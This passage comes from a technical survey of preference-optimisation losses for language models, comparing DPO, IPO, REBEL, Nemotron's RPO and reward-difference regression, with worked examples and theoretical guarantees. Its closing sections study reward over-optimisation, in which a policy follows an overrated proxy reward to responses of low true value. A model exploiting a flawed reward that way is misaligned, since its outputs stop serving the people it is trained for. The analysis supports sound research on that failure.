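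When GPT-4 compared outputs from policies with 2.8 billion parameters, value-based calibration beat DPO by 20.9 percentage points (wins minus losses) on Reddit summaries but by only 6.5 on dialogue. Mao and colleagues attribute the difference to their reward model, which ranked 73.3% of pairs correctly on Reddit and 67.8% on dialogue. This explanation is plausible, but two datasets are too few to establish it. The comparison between methods is fairer than most because both trained on responses scored by the same reward model, but they differ in normalisation as well as in target.

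In April 2024, Gao, Chang and colleagues derived the loss in *REBEL* as a replacement for PPO in reinforcement learning. (This is a different Gao from the one who ran the over-optimisation experiments.) Fisch and colleagues introduced reward model distillation in May, which applies the loss to an existing preference dataset. They trained a reward model on the dataset and used its scores on the same pairs as targets. They credit the two earlier papers as independent work.

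NVIDIA's *Nemotron-4 340B Technical Report* (June 2024) introduced a close relative, reward-aware preference optimisation (RPO). NVIDIA had noticed that some rejected responses were only slightly worse than the preferred ones. DPO still pushed the two apart, so the model unlearned good answers. RPO has the same target as regression, the reward gap, but measures the distance from it differently, as explained below. NVIDIA applied it to a model of 340 billion parameters, far larger than the models in the other three papers. After a round of DPO, NVIDIA ran three rounds of RPO on 300,000 pairs, with a very small added loss that rewards copying the preferred response. Every reported benchmark score rose after the first round of RPO. However, the stage-by-stage results do not include a model trained with DPO for the same number of rounds, so they cannot show how much of the gain came from the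 new loss.

### Fixed or moving reference

Mao and Fisch both collect their pairs once and measure the margin from the same reference policy throughout. REBEL changes both choices and works in rounds:

1. The current policy π_t answers each prompt. A second response comes either from π_t as well or from another source, such as a fixed dataset.
2. The reward model scores both responses.
3. Training minimises the regression loss, with π_t as the reference policy.
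4. The trained policy becomes π_(t+1), and the next round starts from it with new responses.

REBEL's step size η equals 1/β in the notation used here. In most of the language experiments, both responses came from the current policy. In one variant, the policy generated five responses per prompt and only the best and worst were used for training, which widened the reward gap. REBEL needs less memory than PPO because it has no critic, an extra network that PPO trains to predict rewards.

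Resetting the reference changes what β controls. If every round fits its targets perfectly, each one multiplies the policy's probabilities by exp(r/β) and rescales them. After T rounds, the policy is proportional to

π_0(y|x) · exp(T · r(x, y)/β).

Ten rounds with β = 1 therefore end at the same policy as one round with β = 0.1. Each round has a finite target, but the total margin, measured from the initial model, grows with every round. In REBEL, β sets the size of each step, and the number of rounds determines how far the policy moves. A developer who wants to keep the policy near the initial model has to stop early or penalize distance from that model in the reward.

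Gao and colleagues argue that the moving reference makes progress easier to prove. If each update stays close to the initial policy, successive policies can fluctuate around it without steadily improving. This problem only affects methods that repeat the regression on new data, since solving one regression on a fixed dataset produces no successive policies.

A developer can also choose separately whether to reset the reference and whether to generate new pairs. RPO in the Nemotron project reset the reference for each round but used pairs collected beforehand. In *Reward-aware Preference Optimization*, Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2025) describe an online version that keeps the reference fixed and generates new pairs at every step. They also describe an iterative offline version that generates a new dataset and resets the reference only a few times. They expect this version to be less prone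 to reward hacking than fully online training. It is also more efficient because developers can generate the responses for a whole round in bulk.

### IPO as a special case

Regression on reward differences becomes IPO if every preferred response has a reward of 1 and every rejected response has a reward of 0, because the difference is then always 1.

For a maths problem with a checkable answer, it is natural to give a correct answer a reward of 1 and a wrong one 0. Regression and IPO then have the same target on any pair with one correct and one wrong answer. When both answers are correct, the reward gap is 0, so regression aims to keep the ratio of their probabilities the same as in the reference model. IPO can't use such a pair because it requires a preferred answer.

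With ordinary comparisons, though, the "reward" of 1 belongs to a label rather than to a response. The same response can win one comparison and lose another, and no single score for it fits both. For example, the labels for three responses might favour a over b, b over c, and a over c. IPO sets a target margin of 1 for each pair. But margins add up, so if a is 1 above b and b is 1 above c, a must be 2 above c, and the policy cannot meet all three targets. The least-squares compromise is βh = 2/3 for a over b and for b over c, and 4/3 for a over c.

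This compromise is the correct IPO solution. If μ is uniform over the three responses, their win rates are 5/6, 1/2 and 1/6, and with β = 2τ the optimal margin is twice the difference in win rates, which gives 2/3 and 4/3 again. So IPO produces different margins for different pairs if they share responses, but not in a dataset where every response appears only once. Reward gaps never conflict in this way, because the gap between a and c is always the sum of the gaps between a and b and between b and c.

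### Distance and target

Sun and colleagues turned RPO into a general framework. A loss in this framework has two parts, a target for βh and a measure of distance from it. One measure is the squared error. The other is the Bernoulli KL divergence, which first turns both numbers into preference probabilities. Write a for βh and b for the target. The divergence is then

σ(b) · log[σ(b)/σ(a)] + (1 − σ(b)) · log[(1 − σ(b))/(1 − σ(a))].

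Dropping the terms that do not depend on the policy leaves

−σ(b) · log σ(βh) − (1 − σ(b)) · log σ(−βh).

This is the average DPO loss from the previous section, for a pair on which a share σ(b) of the labels favours y1. Nemotron's RPO is therefore DPO with a reward model in place of a large panel of annotators. If the target is infinite, σ(b) = 1 and the loss becomes ordinary DPO. The framework also covers conservative DPO (cDPO), which treats each label as correct only with probability c, so its target is finite and equals log[c/(1 − c)].

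| Method | Distance | Target for βh | Pairs | Reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | Bernoulli KL | infinite | collected beforehand | fixed |
| cDPO | Bernoulli KL | log[c/(1 − c)] | collected beforehand | fixed |
| IPO | squared | 1 | collected beforehand | fixed |
| Value-based calibration | squared | reward gap / standard deviation | sampled once from the initial policy | fixed |
| Reward model distillation | squared | reward gap | collected beforehand | fixed |
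| REBEL | squared | reward gap | new in every round | reset every round |
| Nemotron's RPO | Bernoulli KL | reward gap | collected beforehand | reset every round |

Sun and colleagues list IPO's target as 1/2, following Azar's convention.

The two distances have the same minimum if the policy can set each margin freely, but they lead to different compromises if it cannot. The Bernoulli divergence is about a quarter of Sun's squared distance, ½(a − b)², when the margins are near zero, and a far smaller fraction when they are large. If the target is 8 and the policy has reached 6, half the squared error is 2, but the divergence is only about 0.0015, because annotators would almost always agree at either margin. A policy trained with the squared error will fit small gaps less accurately in order to fit that pair better. If a few very large gaps are errors of the reward model, the Bernoulli divergence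 limits their influence.

*When Are Two RLHF Objectives the Same?* (Gaikwad, 2025) classifies preference losses differently, using an algorithm that reduces them to a standard form. The algorithm also separates DPO from IPO, but it puts DPO and cDPO in the same class. Gaikwad defines equivalence by which responses a method ranks higher, not by the size of the target, which is infinite for DPO and finite for cDPO. Two losses in the same class can therefore still lead to very different amounts of optimisation.

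### The link to reinforcement learning

With freshly sampled responses, regression on reward differences is the same as REINFORCE leave-one-out (RLOO), a reinforcement learning algorithm. REINFORCE, which dates from 1992, samples a response and changes its log-probability in proportion to its reward minus a baseline. The baseline reduces noise in the updates. In RLOO, the policy samples several responses to a prompt, and the baseline for each is the average reward of the others.

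To include the KL penalty, subtract it from the reward of each response:

R_k = r(x, y_k) − β log[π(y_k|x)/π_ref(y_k|x)].

With two responses, each is the other's baseline. RLOO then moves the parameters in the direction

(R_1 − R_2) · (∇log π(y1|x) − ∇log π(y2|x)).

The difference R_1 − R_2 equals the reward gap minus βh, so the RLOO gradient matches the regression gradient except for the sign and a factor of 2β. The signs differ because RLOO maximizes reward while regression minimizes loss. REBEL noted the resemblance in 2024, and Sun and colleagues later proved the equivalence for any number of responses.

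If we write out the RLOO update for K responses and collect terms, it becomes a sum over all pairs, where each pair's term is the two-response update above divided by K − 1 and doesn't depend on any other response. Gaikwad lists RLOO among the methods that do not reduce to a pairwise loss because its weights depend on the whole group of responses, but this is true only of the weight on a single response. The objection does apply to methods that divide by the group's standard deviation, such as GRPO, the algorithm used to train the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. It also applies to value-based calibration, because a pair's target changes if the other samples for that prompt change.

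The equivalence requires responses sampled from the current policy. On stored responses, the REINFORCE formula no longer estimates the gradient of the policy's expected reward. The regression loss can still use them because its equation holds for any pair of responses, regardless of which model generated them.

### Three pairs with different gaps

Suppose three pairs have true reward gaps of 0.2, 1 and 3, annotators follow the Bradley–Terry model, and the reward model is exact. A single annotator then prefers the better response 55%, 73% and 95% of the time. The table shows each loss's target for βh and its slope with respect to βh at the start of training, when h = 0. A negative slope means that training increases the margin. The rows for one label assume that the label favours the better response.

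| Loss | Target, gap 0.2 | Target, gap 1 | Target, gap 3 | First slope, gap 0.2 | First slope, gap 1 | First slope, gap 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regression | 0.2 | 1 | 3 | −0.4 | −2 | −6 |
| IPO, one label | 1 | 1 | 1 | −2 | −2 | −2 |
| IPO, many labels | 0.10 | 0.46 | 0.91 | −0.20 | −0.92 | −1.81 |
| DPO, one label | infinite | infinite | infinite | −0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| DPO, many labels | 0.2 | 1 | 3 | −0.05 | −0.23 | −0.45 |

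Regression has the same target as DPO with many labels per pair, so its target policy is no better than the one DPO would reach with unlimited annotation. Regression replaces the missing labels with estimates from a reward model trained on many other pairs, and it works well only if those estimates are accurate.

Single-label IPO gives too large a margin to the pair with a reward gap of 0.2 and too small a margin to the pair with a gap of 3. With β = 1, it multiplies the odds of the better response by 2.7 in every pair, while the optimal policy multiplies them by 1.2, 2.7 and 20 for gaps of 0.2, 1 and 3. The label on the close pair also favours the worse response 45% of the time. When it does, the IPO and DPO targets reverse, but the regression target stays at 0.2.

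More labels help IPO but do not make it match the reward gaps. The targets increase in the right order, but they cannot exceed 1, so the largest is 9 times the smallest instead of 15 times. Halving β is equivalent to doubling the IPO targets to 0.20, 0.92 and 1.81. The targets for the two smaller gaps are then about right, but the target for the largest is still far too small.

DPO and IPO begin training in exactly the same direction, because IPO's first slope is four times DPO's for any set of labels, and the learning rate can offset a constant factor. The two methods diverge only as the margins grow. Regression differs from the first step, because the pair with a gap of 3 has 15 times the influence of the pair with a gap of 0.2. Nemotron's RPO has the same targets as regression, but its slopes (last row of the table) never exceed 0.5, so a reward gap of 30 would have only slightly more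 influence than a gap of 3.

### The scale of the reward

DPO and IPO use only the order of two responses. If a reward model supplies the labels by picking the higher score, doubling every reward or taking its logarithm changes none of the labels. In a regression loss, however, doubling the rewards doubles every target. With β = 1, a pair whose original reward gap was 3 then has its odds multiplied by about 400 instead of 20, and the first gradient is twice as large. Two reward models that agree on the order of every pair can therefore produce very different policies.

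A constant factor is easy to correct, because multiplying the rewards by c moves the minimum exactly as dividing β by c would:

(βh − c · [r(x, y1) − r(x, y2)])² = c² · ((β/c) · h − [r(x, y1) − r(x, y2)])².

For this reason, Sun and colleagues left the reward scale at 1 and tuned only β when they used a squared distance. With the Bernoulli divergence, the minimum on a single pair also depends only on the ratio of the reward scale to β, but the reward scale changes the shape of the loss too, so they tuned both and tried reward scales from 1 to 100. At a scale of 100, even a gap of 0.1 becomes a target of 10. Because σ(10) is 0.99995, the loss is then almost identical to DPO's.

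Tuning β cannot correct a reward scale that varies across pairs. A reward model might spread its scores widely on coding questions and narrowly on poems, or compress the differences among its best answers. With a single β, the policy moves too far on some pairs and not far enough on others. Rewards fitted with the Bradley–Terry loss have a meaningful unit, since a gap of 1 should mean that the higher-scored response is preferred 73% of the time. Scores from other sources, such as ratings on a scale from 0 to 4, have no such unit. Value-based calibration removes differences in scale between prompts, but it also removes real differences in how much the choice of response matters.

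### Regression on single responses

Subtracting two responses is only one way to deal with the partition function Z(x). The original equation also holds for a single response:

β log[π_r(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)] = r(x, y) − V(x), where V(x) = β log Z(x).

*Exploratory Preference Optimization* (2024) writes it in this form. V(x) is the highest value that the KL-penalised objective can reach on the prompt, so the equation compares each response with the best achievable average. A loss based on it, (β log[π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)] − r(x, y) + V(x))², needs only one scored response per prompt, but it also needs V(x), which is unknown. Gao and colleagues wrote this version first, then switched to pairs to avoid that term. They criticise a self-play method from the same year for treating the partition function as a constant.

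Several methods from 2025 estimate V(x) or are set up so that its value is known. Kimi k1.5, a reasoning model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, uses the average reward of several sampled responses. This works well when β is large. Suppose the reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and the reference is right half the time. The average reward is 0.5, while V(x) is 0.51 for β = 10, 0.62 for β = 1 and 0.93 for β = 0.1. If the responses come from the current policy, an error in V(x) acts like a poor baseline in REINFORCE, which adds noise but no bias, whereas on stored responses the error distorts the result.

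A*-PO estimates V(x) before training. The reference policy answers each prompt several times, and the estimate is β times the logarithm of the average of exp(r/β). Training then needs only one new response per prompt at each step. When β is small, rare successes dominate this average, so missing them makes the estimate too low. If the reference policy solves a problem 1% of the time and β = 0.1, V is 0.54, but eight attempts will all fail 92% of the time and give an estimate of 0.

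QRPO (quantile reward policy optimisation) changes the reward so that Z is known exactly. It replaces each reward with its quantile, the share of the reference policy's responses that score no higher. If there are no ties, the quantiles of the reference's own responses are spread evenly between 0 and 1, whatever the prompt, so

Z = β · (e^(1/β) − 1).

The result does not depend on the scale of the reward model, because stretching or compressing its scores leaves the quantiles unchanged. But quantiles discard the size of the gaps between scores. A response at the 90th percentile has the same target whether it is far better than the median response or only slightly better.

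## What does minimising such a loss guarantee?

A low loss matters only if it implies a good policy. For reward-difference regression, Fisch and colleagues proved that it does under ideal conditions. The policy with the lowest loss is then also the one that maximises reward minus the KL penalty (Theorem 1), so training on scored pairs ends where perfect reinforcement learning would. The theorem has four conditions:

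1. The reference policy gives every possible response a probability above zero.
2. Every pair of responses to every prompt has some chance of appearing in the training data.
3. The reward is a single finite number for each prompt and response.
4. The minimisation ranges over all possible policies, including those that no particular network can represent.

The theorem holds for any β above zero.

### From zero error to the optimal policy

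The first of the proof's two steps shows that the minimum loss is zero. The optimal policy π_r satisfies βh = r(x, y1) − r(x, y2) on every pair, so its loss is zero, and an average of squares cannot be negative.

The second step shows that no other policy has zero loss. Suppose some policy π does. Its error must be zero on every pair that can appear, which by the second condition means every pair. Pick one response y0 and compare every other response with it. Zero error means that

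β log[π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)] − r(x, y) = β log[π(y0|x)/π_ref(y0|x)] − r(x, y0).

The right-hand side does not contain y, so the left-hand side has the same value for every response. Call that value −V(x). Solving for π gives

π(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) · exp(−V(x)/β).

The probabilities have to add up to one, which forces exp(V(x)/β) to equal Z(x), so π is π_r.

How often each pair appears in the dataset does not affect the minimiser, even if one pair appears a million times as often as another. The second condition is stronger than the proof needs. If the error is zero on the pairs (A, B) and (B, C), it is also zero on (A, C), because both margins and reward gaps add up. A thousand responses form 499,500 pairs, but 999 pairs are enough if they link all the responses together. Every response needs a link because otherwise no equation determines its share of the total probability.

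### Why the proof fails for a constant target

Fisch and colleagues describe Theorem 1 as a generalisation of IPO. However, the theorem requires each response to have a single reward, while IPO assigns rewards of 1 and 0 to labels.

Take the three responses from the previous section, here called A, B and C, where the labels favour A over B, B over C and A over C. Write u for the value of βh between A and B, and v for its value between B and C. The value between A and C is then u + v, so the total squared error is

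(u − 1)² + (v − 1)² + (u + v − 1)².

Setting both slopes to zero gives 2u + v = 2 and u + 2v = 2. The solution is the compromise from the previous section, with margins of 2/3, 2/3 and 4/3. Each pair misses its target by 1/3, so the squared errors sum to 1/3, and no network can get below that. If the targets instead come from a reward model that scores the responses 2, 1 and 0, they are 1, 1 and 2, and the loss can reach zero.

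When the loss cannot reach zero, the frequency of each pair affects the solution. If the dataset contains the pair A and C ten times as often as each of the others, IPO's margin for that pair falls from 1.33 to 1.05. If it contains the pair a tenth as often, the margin rises to 1.83. Regression on the rewards gives 2 in both cases.

Azar and colleagues proved that the compromise is still optimal for the win rates if both responses in each pair are drawn independently from the same distribution. *New Desiderata for Direct Preference Optimization* adds that labels can replace reward differences in this way because the reward is a win rate, and that this does not generally work for other rewards. IPO therefore needs pairs from a particular source, while regression can use pairs from any source that covers the responses but needs a score for each response.

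Wills, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization*, give a general test of whether pairwise targets can all hold at once. Let f(A, B) be the target margin of A over B, with f(B, A) = −f(A, B). The targets are differences between scores if and only if

f(A, B) + f(B, C) + f(C, A) = 0

for every three responses. To find the scores, choose any one response and score every response by its target margin over that one. Reward gaps always pass the test, because each reward enters once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. IPO's constant targets fail it, since 1 + 1 − 1 = 1.

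When each pair has many labels, DPO's targets are the log-odds of the annotators' votes. These targets sum to zero around every cycle of responses only if the votes follow the Bradley–Terry model, which requires more than a consistent ranking. Suppose 80% of annotators prefer A to B, 80% prefer B to C, and 80% prefer A to C. The log-odds for A over B, B over C, and C over A then sum to 1.39 instead of zero, because the Bradley–Terry model would require 94% to prefer A to C. Wills and colleagues showed that a larger network does not remove the error caused by such a mismatch.

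### When the data leave responses out

Real datasets cannot contain every possible response, so they violate the second condition of Theorem 1. For example, suppose a prompt has three possible responses, A, B and C, with rewards of 1, 0 and −5, the reference policy picks each a third of the time, and β = 1. If the dataset contains only A and B, the loss is zero whenever A is e times as likely as B, whatever the probability of C.

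| | A | B | C | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward | 1 | 0 | −5 | |
| Reference policy | 33.3% | 33.3% | 33.3% | −1.33 |
| Optimal policy | 73.0% | 26.8% | 0.2% | 0.72 |
| Another policy with zero loss | 0.73% | 0.27% | 99% | −4.94 |

C can have any probability from zero to just under 100%, so infinitely many policies have zero loss, and some are far worse than the policy that training started from. More generally, the pairs in a dataset link the responses to a prompt into groups. The loss fixes the relative probabilities within each group but not the group's total probability. In a dataset with one pair per prompt, every response outside the pair is a group of its own.

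Fisch and colleagues argue that any finite reward adds regularisation and avoids DPO's degenerate optima, in which rejected responses have zero probability. A finite reward does rule out probabilities of exactly zero, because the probabilities of A and B must keep a finite ratio, but both can still be arbitrarily close to zero.

Training can reach different zero-loss policies depending on the network and the optimiser. If each response has its own parameter, gradient descent raises A's score by 0.5, lowers B's by 0.5 and leaves C's unchanged. C's share then falls from 33.3% to 30.7%, which is harmless.

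Shared parameters can make the outcome worse. In the earlier bag-of-words example, regression changes the word scores in the same direction as DPO but stops at the target. With β = 0.1 and a reward gap of 0.1, it stops at h = 1, where the preferred sentence has a probability of 0.22% and "cat cat cat cat" has 1%. With a reward gap of 0.6, the target is h = 6, and training ends at the same degenerate policy as DPO. In this example, a finite target helps only if it is small compared with β.

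### Repeated regression on fresh responses

REBEL, which resets the reference policy and samples new responses every round, has a different kind of guarantee. Gao and colleagues first consider the ideal case, in which each round fits every reward gap exactly. REBEL is then identical to mirror descent, an optimisation method that improves a solution in steps and penalises each step for its distance from the current solution, measured here by KL divergence. The average reward never falls from one round to the next, and the KL divergence of each step is bounded if the rewards are.

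Exact mirror descent also approaches the highest possible reward at a rate of 1/T, where T is the number of rounds. This follows from the previous section's result that the policy after T rounds is the optimal policy for a KL penalty of β/T. No other policy π* can do better on that objective, so the shortfall in average reward relative to π* is at most

(β/T) · KL(π* ‖ π_0).

If π* always gives the best response and the initial policy gives it with probability one in a million, the KL divergence is log(1,000,000), or 13.8. With β = 1, the shortfall after 100 rounds is at most 0.14.

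No real training run fits every gap exactly. Gao and colleagues therefore replace exact fit with a much weaker assumption about averages. In each round, one response comes from the current policy π_t and the other from a distribution μ. Let ε be an upper limit on the average squared error on such pairs. This is the error on the whole distribution of pairs, so fitting the training sample alone does not make it small. With a suitable step size, at least one of the T policies then has a shortfall relative to π* of order

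√(1/T) + √(Cε).

Regret is the shortfall relative to a comparison policy. The first term of the regret bound comes from taking limited steps, and it shrinks with more rounds, but more slowly than it would if the regression made no errors. The second term does not shrink with more rounds because it depends on how well each regression fits and on the coverage coefficient C, the largest value of π*(y|x)/μ(y|x) over all prompts and responses.

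The bound includes C because training controls the error on responses from μ, while the comparison with π* depends on the error on responses from π*. Suppose the fit is perfect except on one response, which μ generates 1% of the time and π* 50% of the time. The average squared error under π* is then 50 times that under μ. If π* can generate a response that μ never generates, C is infinite and the bound guarantees nothing.

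C can be enormous for language. Suppose π* makes each token in a response 1.1 times as likely as μ does. The summaries in REBEL's experiments are 53 tokens long, and at that length the ratio is about 156. For 500 tokens, it is about 5 · 10^20. Gao and colleagues chose this definition for its simplicity and note that the analysis extends to less demanding measures of coverage.

The constants are also large. For an initial policy that is uniform over |Y| possible responses, the full bound is 2A · √(log|Y|/T) + √(10Cε), where A limits how far any fitted reward can lie from the policy's average. For other initial policies, the same proof works with KL(π* ‖ π_0) replacing log|Y|. With a KL divergence of 13.8 and A = 1, the first term falls below 0.1 only after about 5,500 rounds. Gao and colleagues ran three rounds in their experiment with the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3. The theorem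 is therefore more useful for identifying which quantities matter than for predicting any run's performance.

### What fresh sampling adds

In the three-response example, the stored pairs contain only A and B. A policy that always picks A has finite coverage under these data. The policy with 99% of its probability on C has zero error on the stored pairs but is far worse than the policy that always picks A. The regret bound does not apply here because it requires one response in each pair to come from the current policy.

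If the 99% policy generated its own pairs, about 2% of them would contain C together with A or B. The margin between A and C is −4.9, measured from the uniform reference, and the target is 6, so the squared error on such a pair is about 119. The average loss on fresh pairs would be about 2.4 instead of zero, and the gradient would make C less likely.

The proof uses fresh responses from the current policy because the regression has to be accurate on what that policy generates as well as on what π* generates. Both matter because a response is worth making more likely if its reward exceeds the policy's current average. Developers can instead draw the first response from another distribution ν_t, but the bound then has an extra factor, the largest value of π_t(y|x)/ν_t(y|x). For a fixed dataset, this factor can grow as training moves the policy away from the responses in the data.

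Fresh sampling does not supply good responses that the policy never produces. In most of REBEL's language experiments, μ was the current policy, so C was large for any π* that often produces responses the current policy rarely produced. In the version that keeps the best and worst of five samples, choosing the best makes a rare, high-scoring response almost five times as likely, which lowers C by at most a factor of five.

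The bound also compares average rewards without a KL penalty, so it does not guarantee that the policy stays near the initial model. Gao and colleagues handled that separately in their experiments by subtracting a penalty from the reward based on the policy's distance from the initial model.

They extended the analysis to annotators whose preferences form cycles, which no reward can represent. The target is then the difference between two responses' win rates against the current policy, which lies between −1 and 1. Each response has its own win rate, so these targets meet the condition that Wills and colleagues describe. The average of the learned policies is guaranteed to come close to a policy that no other policy beats. But μ now has to cover every possible policy rather than one π*, so C becomes 1 divided by the smallest probability that μ gives to any response.

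### How much data a good fit needs

The regret bound takes ε as given. Gao and colleagues estimate it for one simple case, in which both the reward and the policy's log-probabilities (up to a constant for each prompt) are weighted sums of the same d features. Training is then ordinary linear regression, and ε is typically proportional to d/n, where n is the number of pairs. That is the usual rate for noisy targets, but a reward model gives a response the same score every time, so in this exactly linear case d suitable pairs would be enough to determine all the weights. Large networks are not linear, and their error depends on how well they generalise from the training pairs.

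A reward model must also be learned from data. *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* (Shi, Song and colleagues, 2025) compares DPO with two-stage RLHF on a task where the true reward depends on only k of d features. With n labelled pairs, DPO's estimation error is at least proportional to d/n. Fitting a reward model restricted to a small set of features reduces the error to about k · log(d)/n. For d = 10,000, k = 10 and n = 100,000, these are 0.1 and 0.0009, ignoring constants. DPO cannot reduce its error in the same way because a reward that depends on few features does not necessarily correspond to a policy with that simple structure.

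Regression on reward differences might share this advantage, because it needs labels only to train the reward model and can then train the policy on as many unlabelled pairs as the reward model can score. But Shi and colleagues did not analyse this kind of regression, and their result requires a reward model designed to exploit sparsity, whereas ordinary reward training does not exploit it. Wills and colleagues also derived finite-sample bounds, but for the logistic loss.

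### Policies that cannot fit every target

Theorem 1 is about the minimum over all policies, but developers train a particular network for a limited time, often with weight decay. *New Desiderata for Direct Preference Optimization* proves that under constraints like these, the step that derives some preference losses from the RLHF objective no longer strictly holds. Gao and colleagues expect the problem to be small because transformers are very flexible. Theoretical work from 2025 shows what can happen when the problem is not small.

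*Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee, 2025) proves that DPO selects the implicit reward closest to the true reward among those the network can express. The distance is the Bernoulli KL divergence, weighted by how many times each pair appears in the data. The weights do not matter if the network can express the true reward, but otherwise they can determine whether training improves or harms the policy, even with unlimited labels and no noise beyond the Bradley–Terry model.

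The example has three responses with rewards of 1, 2 and 0, and a policy with a single parameter θ that gives them probabilities proportional to e^θ, e^(−θ) and 1. Training starts at θ = 0, where all three are equally likely. Raising θ correctly favours the first response over the third, but it also makes the second response, which is the best, less likely. If most of the data compare the first response with the third, DPO raises θ, and the average reward falls.

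Gopalan and colleagues proved this for DPO's loss, but the squared loss fails in the same way. With β = 1, the policy's margins are θ for the first response over the third, 2θ for the first over the second, and −θ for the second over the third. The targets are 1, −1 and 2. Writing w13, w12 and w23 for the frequencies of these pairs, the best fit is

θ = (w13 − 2·w12 − 2·w23)/(w13 + 4·w12 + w23).

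| Training pairs | θ | Response 1 | Response 2 (best) | Response 3 | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (start) | 0 | 33.3% | 33.3% | 33.3% | 1.00 |
| Ten of 1 and 3 for each of the others | 0.40 | 47.2% | 21.2% | 31.6% | 0.90 |
| All pairs equally often | −0.50 | 18.6% | 50.6% | 30.7% | 1.20 |
| Fresh pairs from the current policy | −1.00 | 9.1% | 66.4% | 24.5% | 1.42 |

In the second row, the reward model is exact and the data cover every pair, yet training makes the policy worse. DPO with unlimited labels would end at almost the same θ.

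The method in the last row keeps the reference fixed and draws new pairs from the policy at every step. It gives the best result because its average regression update follows the gradient of the KL-regularised objective, as the link with RLOO in the previous section implies. Training can stop only where no small change in θ would improve that objective. This example has only one such point, which is the best policy that the single parameter allows. A large network could still stop at a local optimum.

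Online DPO lacks this property. Shi and colleagues proved that when the reward model can express the true reward but the policy class does not contain the optimal policy, two-stage RLHF with perfect optimisation finds the best policy in the class, while DPO can find a worse one even with infinite data. They also constructed a case where online DPO does no better than ordinary DPO, even with a sampling scheme designed to bring it close to the RLHF objective. When the policy class contains the optimal policy but the reward model cannot express the true reward, DPO can find a better policy than RLHF.

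Gopalan and colleagues propose a remedy called AuxDPO. It adds extra variables to the DPO loss to absorb parts of the reward that the policy cannot represent, and it outperformed DPO in their tests on language models.

### Which reward the guarantees concern

All of these results are relative to the reward that the developer supplies. Fisch and colleagues state Theorem 1 for the true reward r*, but note that r* is usually unknown and has to be replaced by a model trained on preference data. The theorem still holds for a learned reward r̂, but the minimiser is then proportional to π_ref(y|x) · exp(r̂(x, y)/β). With β = 0.1, an error of 0.5 in a reward gap changes the odds between the two responses by a factor of about 150. REBEL's regret is also measured in the supplied reward, so reducing ε to zero only makes the policy follow that reward more exactly.

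The regret bound does not limit how far a benchmark score can fall. When REBEL was used to train Llama 3 over three rounds, the model's score on Arena-Hard, a benchmark of difficult user requests, rose from 22.3 to 34.5 after the first round, then fell to 30.4 after the second and 30.0 after the third. Gao and colleagues suspect overfitting to the training prompts. Another possible cause is over-optimisation of the reward model, and the two cannot be distinguished from the scores alone. Both explanations are consistent with the bound.

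## If the reward model is wrong, should a dynamic target help or hurt?

Regression to a dynamic target fits the policy to whatever reward the developer supplies, so a wrong reward produces a wrong policy. IPO also has errors, which come from wrong labels and from a constant target that does not suit most pairs. Which method does less damage depends on the kind of error and on how far the policy moves.

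### The case for dynamic targets

Dynamic targets are finite and stay close to zero on near-ties. As the three-pair example showed, IPO sets a target of 1 even for those pairs, and a single label often gives that target the wrong sign.

A reward model also pools evidence from thousands of comparisons, so one mislabelled pair barely changes its scores. IPO applies the full target margin to the wrong label, so the policy itself has to average out the error across similar pairs.

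We can measure what this is worth on a single pair. Suppose the true reward gap is g and one annotator labels the pair according to the Bradley–Terry model. IPO's target is then either 1 or −1, and its root-mean-square distance from g is

√(1 + g² − 2g · tanh(g/2)).

A single label's typical error is 1.00 for a reward gap of 0.2, 1.04 for a gap of 1 and 2.14 for a gap of 3. A reward model therefore gives a better target than a single label if its typical error in the gap is below about 1. An error of 1 is large, since it turns an even split between annotators into a 73% preference.

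Unlike regression's margins, IPO's also depend on which pairs the dataset contains. Fisch and colleagues calculated this effect for n responses that annotators always rank in the same order. If the dataset compares only neighbours in the ranking, IPO's margin between the best and worst response is n − 1 times the target margin. If it compares every pair, the margin is only 2(n − 1)/n times the target. For ten responses, adding the remaining pairs reduces the margin from 9 times the target to 1.8, even though every added label is consistent with the ranking. The smaller margin is correct by IPO's own standard, the win rate, and the larger one results from the missing pairs.

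### The case for a fixed target

The main objection to dynamic targets is that their errors are unbounded. If a reward model overrates a response by 10, the target margin is too large by 10, and the optimal policy multiplies that response's odds by an extra e^(10/β). IPO uses only the order of the two responses, so its target on a pair stays at 1 or −1 however large the reward model's error.

A reward model's errors are also less likely to cancel out than annotators' errors. When annotators make independent mistakes on different pairs, a policy that generalises across pairs averages many of them away. But a reward model that has learned to favour long answers errs in the same direction on every pair. The calculation above ignores this difference, so it makes the reward model look better than it is.

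*Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* gives an exact example of the optimum, using five possible outputs with known probabilities and rewards. The policy is proportional to the reference probability times exp(λ · proxy), which minimises the reward-difference regression loss with β = 1/λ. When the proxy overrates two poor outputs that the reference policy rarely produces, the true reward rises from 0.31 to about 0.67 as β falls, then drops to 0.40 at β = 0.05. When the proxy instead overrates the most common output, which is worthless, the true reward falls from the start as β decreases.

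### Three responses, one of them overrated

We can compare the two targets in a smaller example, where a prompt has three possible responses, A, B and C, with true rewards of 1, 0.5 and 0. The reference policy is uniform, so its average true reward is 0.5. The proxy reward is correct for A and B but too high for C.

Suppose first that the proxy gives C a score of 2. With β = 1, regression makes each response's probability proportional to exp(proxy score), so C's probability is 62.9%. The average true reward falls to 0.30.

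For the fixed target, suppose the proxy labels each pair by picking the response with the higher score. C then beats A, A beats B, and C beats B, each with a target of 1. As derived in the previous section, the best compromise between these targets gives scores of 2/3 for C, 0 for A and −2/3 for B. C gets 56.3% of the probability, and the true reward is 0.36. The fixed target does less damage because it does not depend on how far the proxy places C above A.

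Now suppose the proxy gives C a score of 1.05. Regression treats A and C as almost equal, and the true reward is 0.49. The fixed target still gives 0.36 because the proxy's ranking has not changed, and it counts C's lead of 0.05 as a full win. At β = 1, the two methods give the same true reward when the proxy scores C at about 1.68.

No policy in this comparison beats the reference. Both methods use a proxy that ranks the worst response first, and they differ only in how strongly they follow its ranking.

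### The comparison at equal KL distance

The policies above also differ in how far they move from the reference. When C scores 2, the regression policy moves 0.193 nats and the fixed-target policy moves 0.133. When C scores 1.05, the regression policy moves only 0.027. A method can therefore look safer just because it moves the policy less, and a developer could get the same safety by choosing a larger β.

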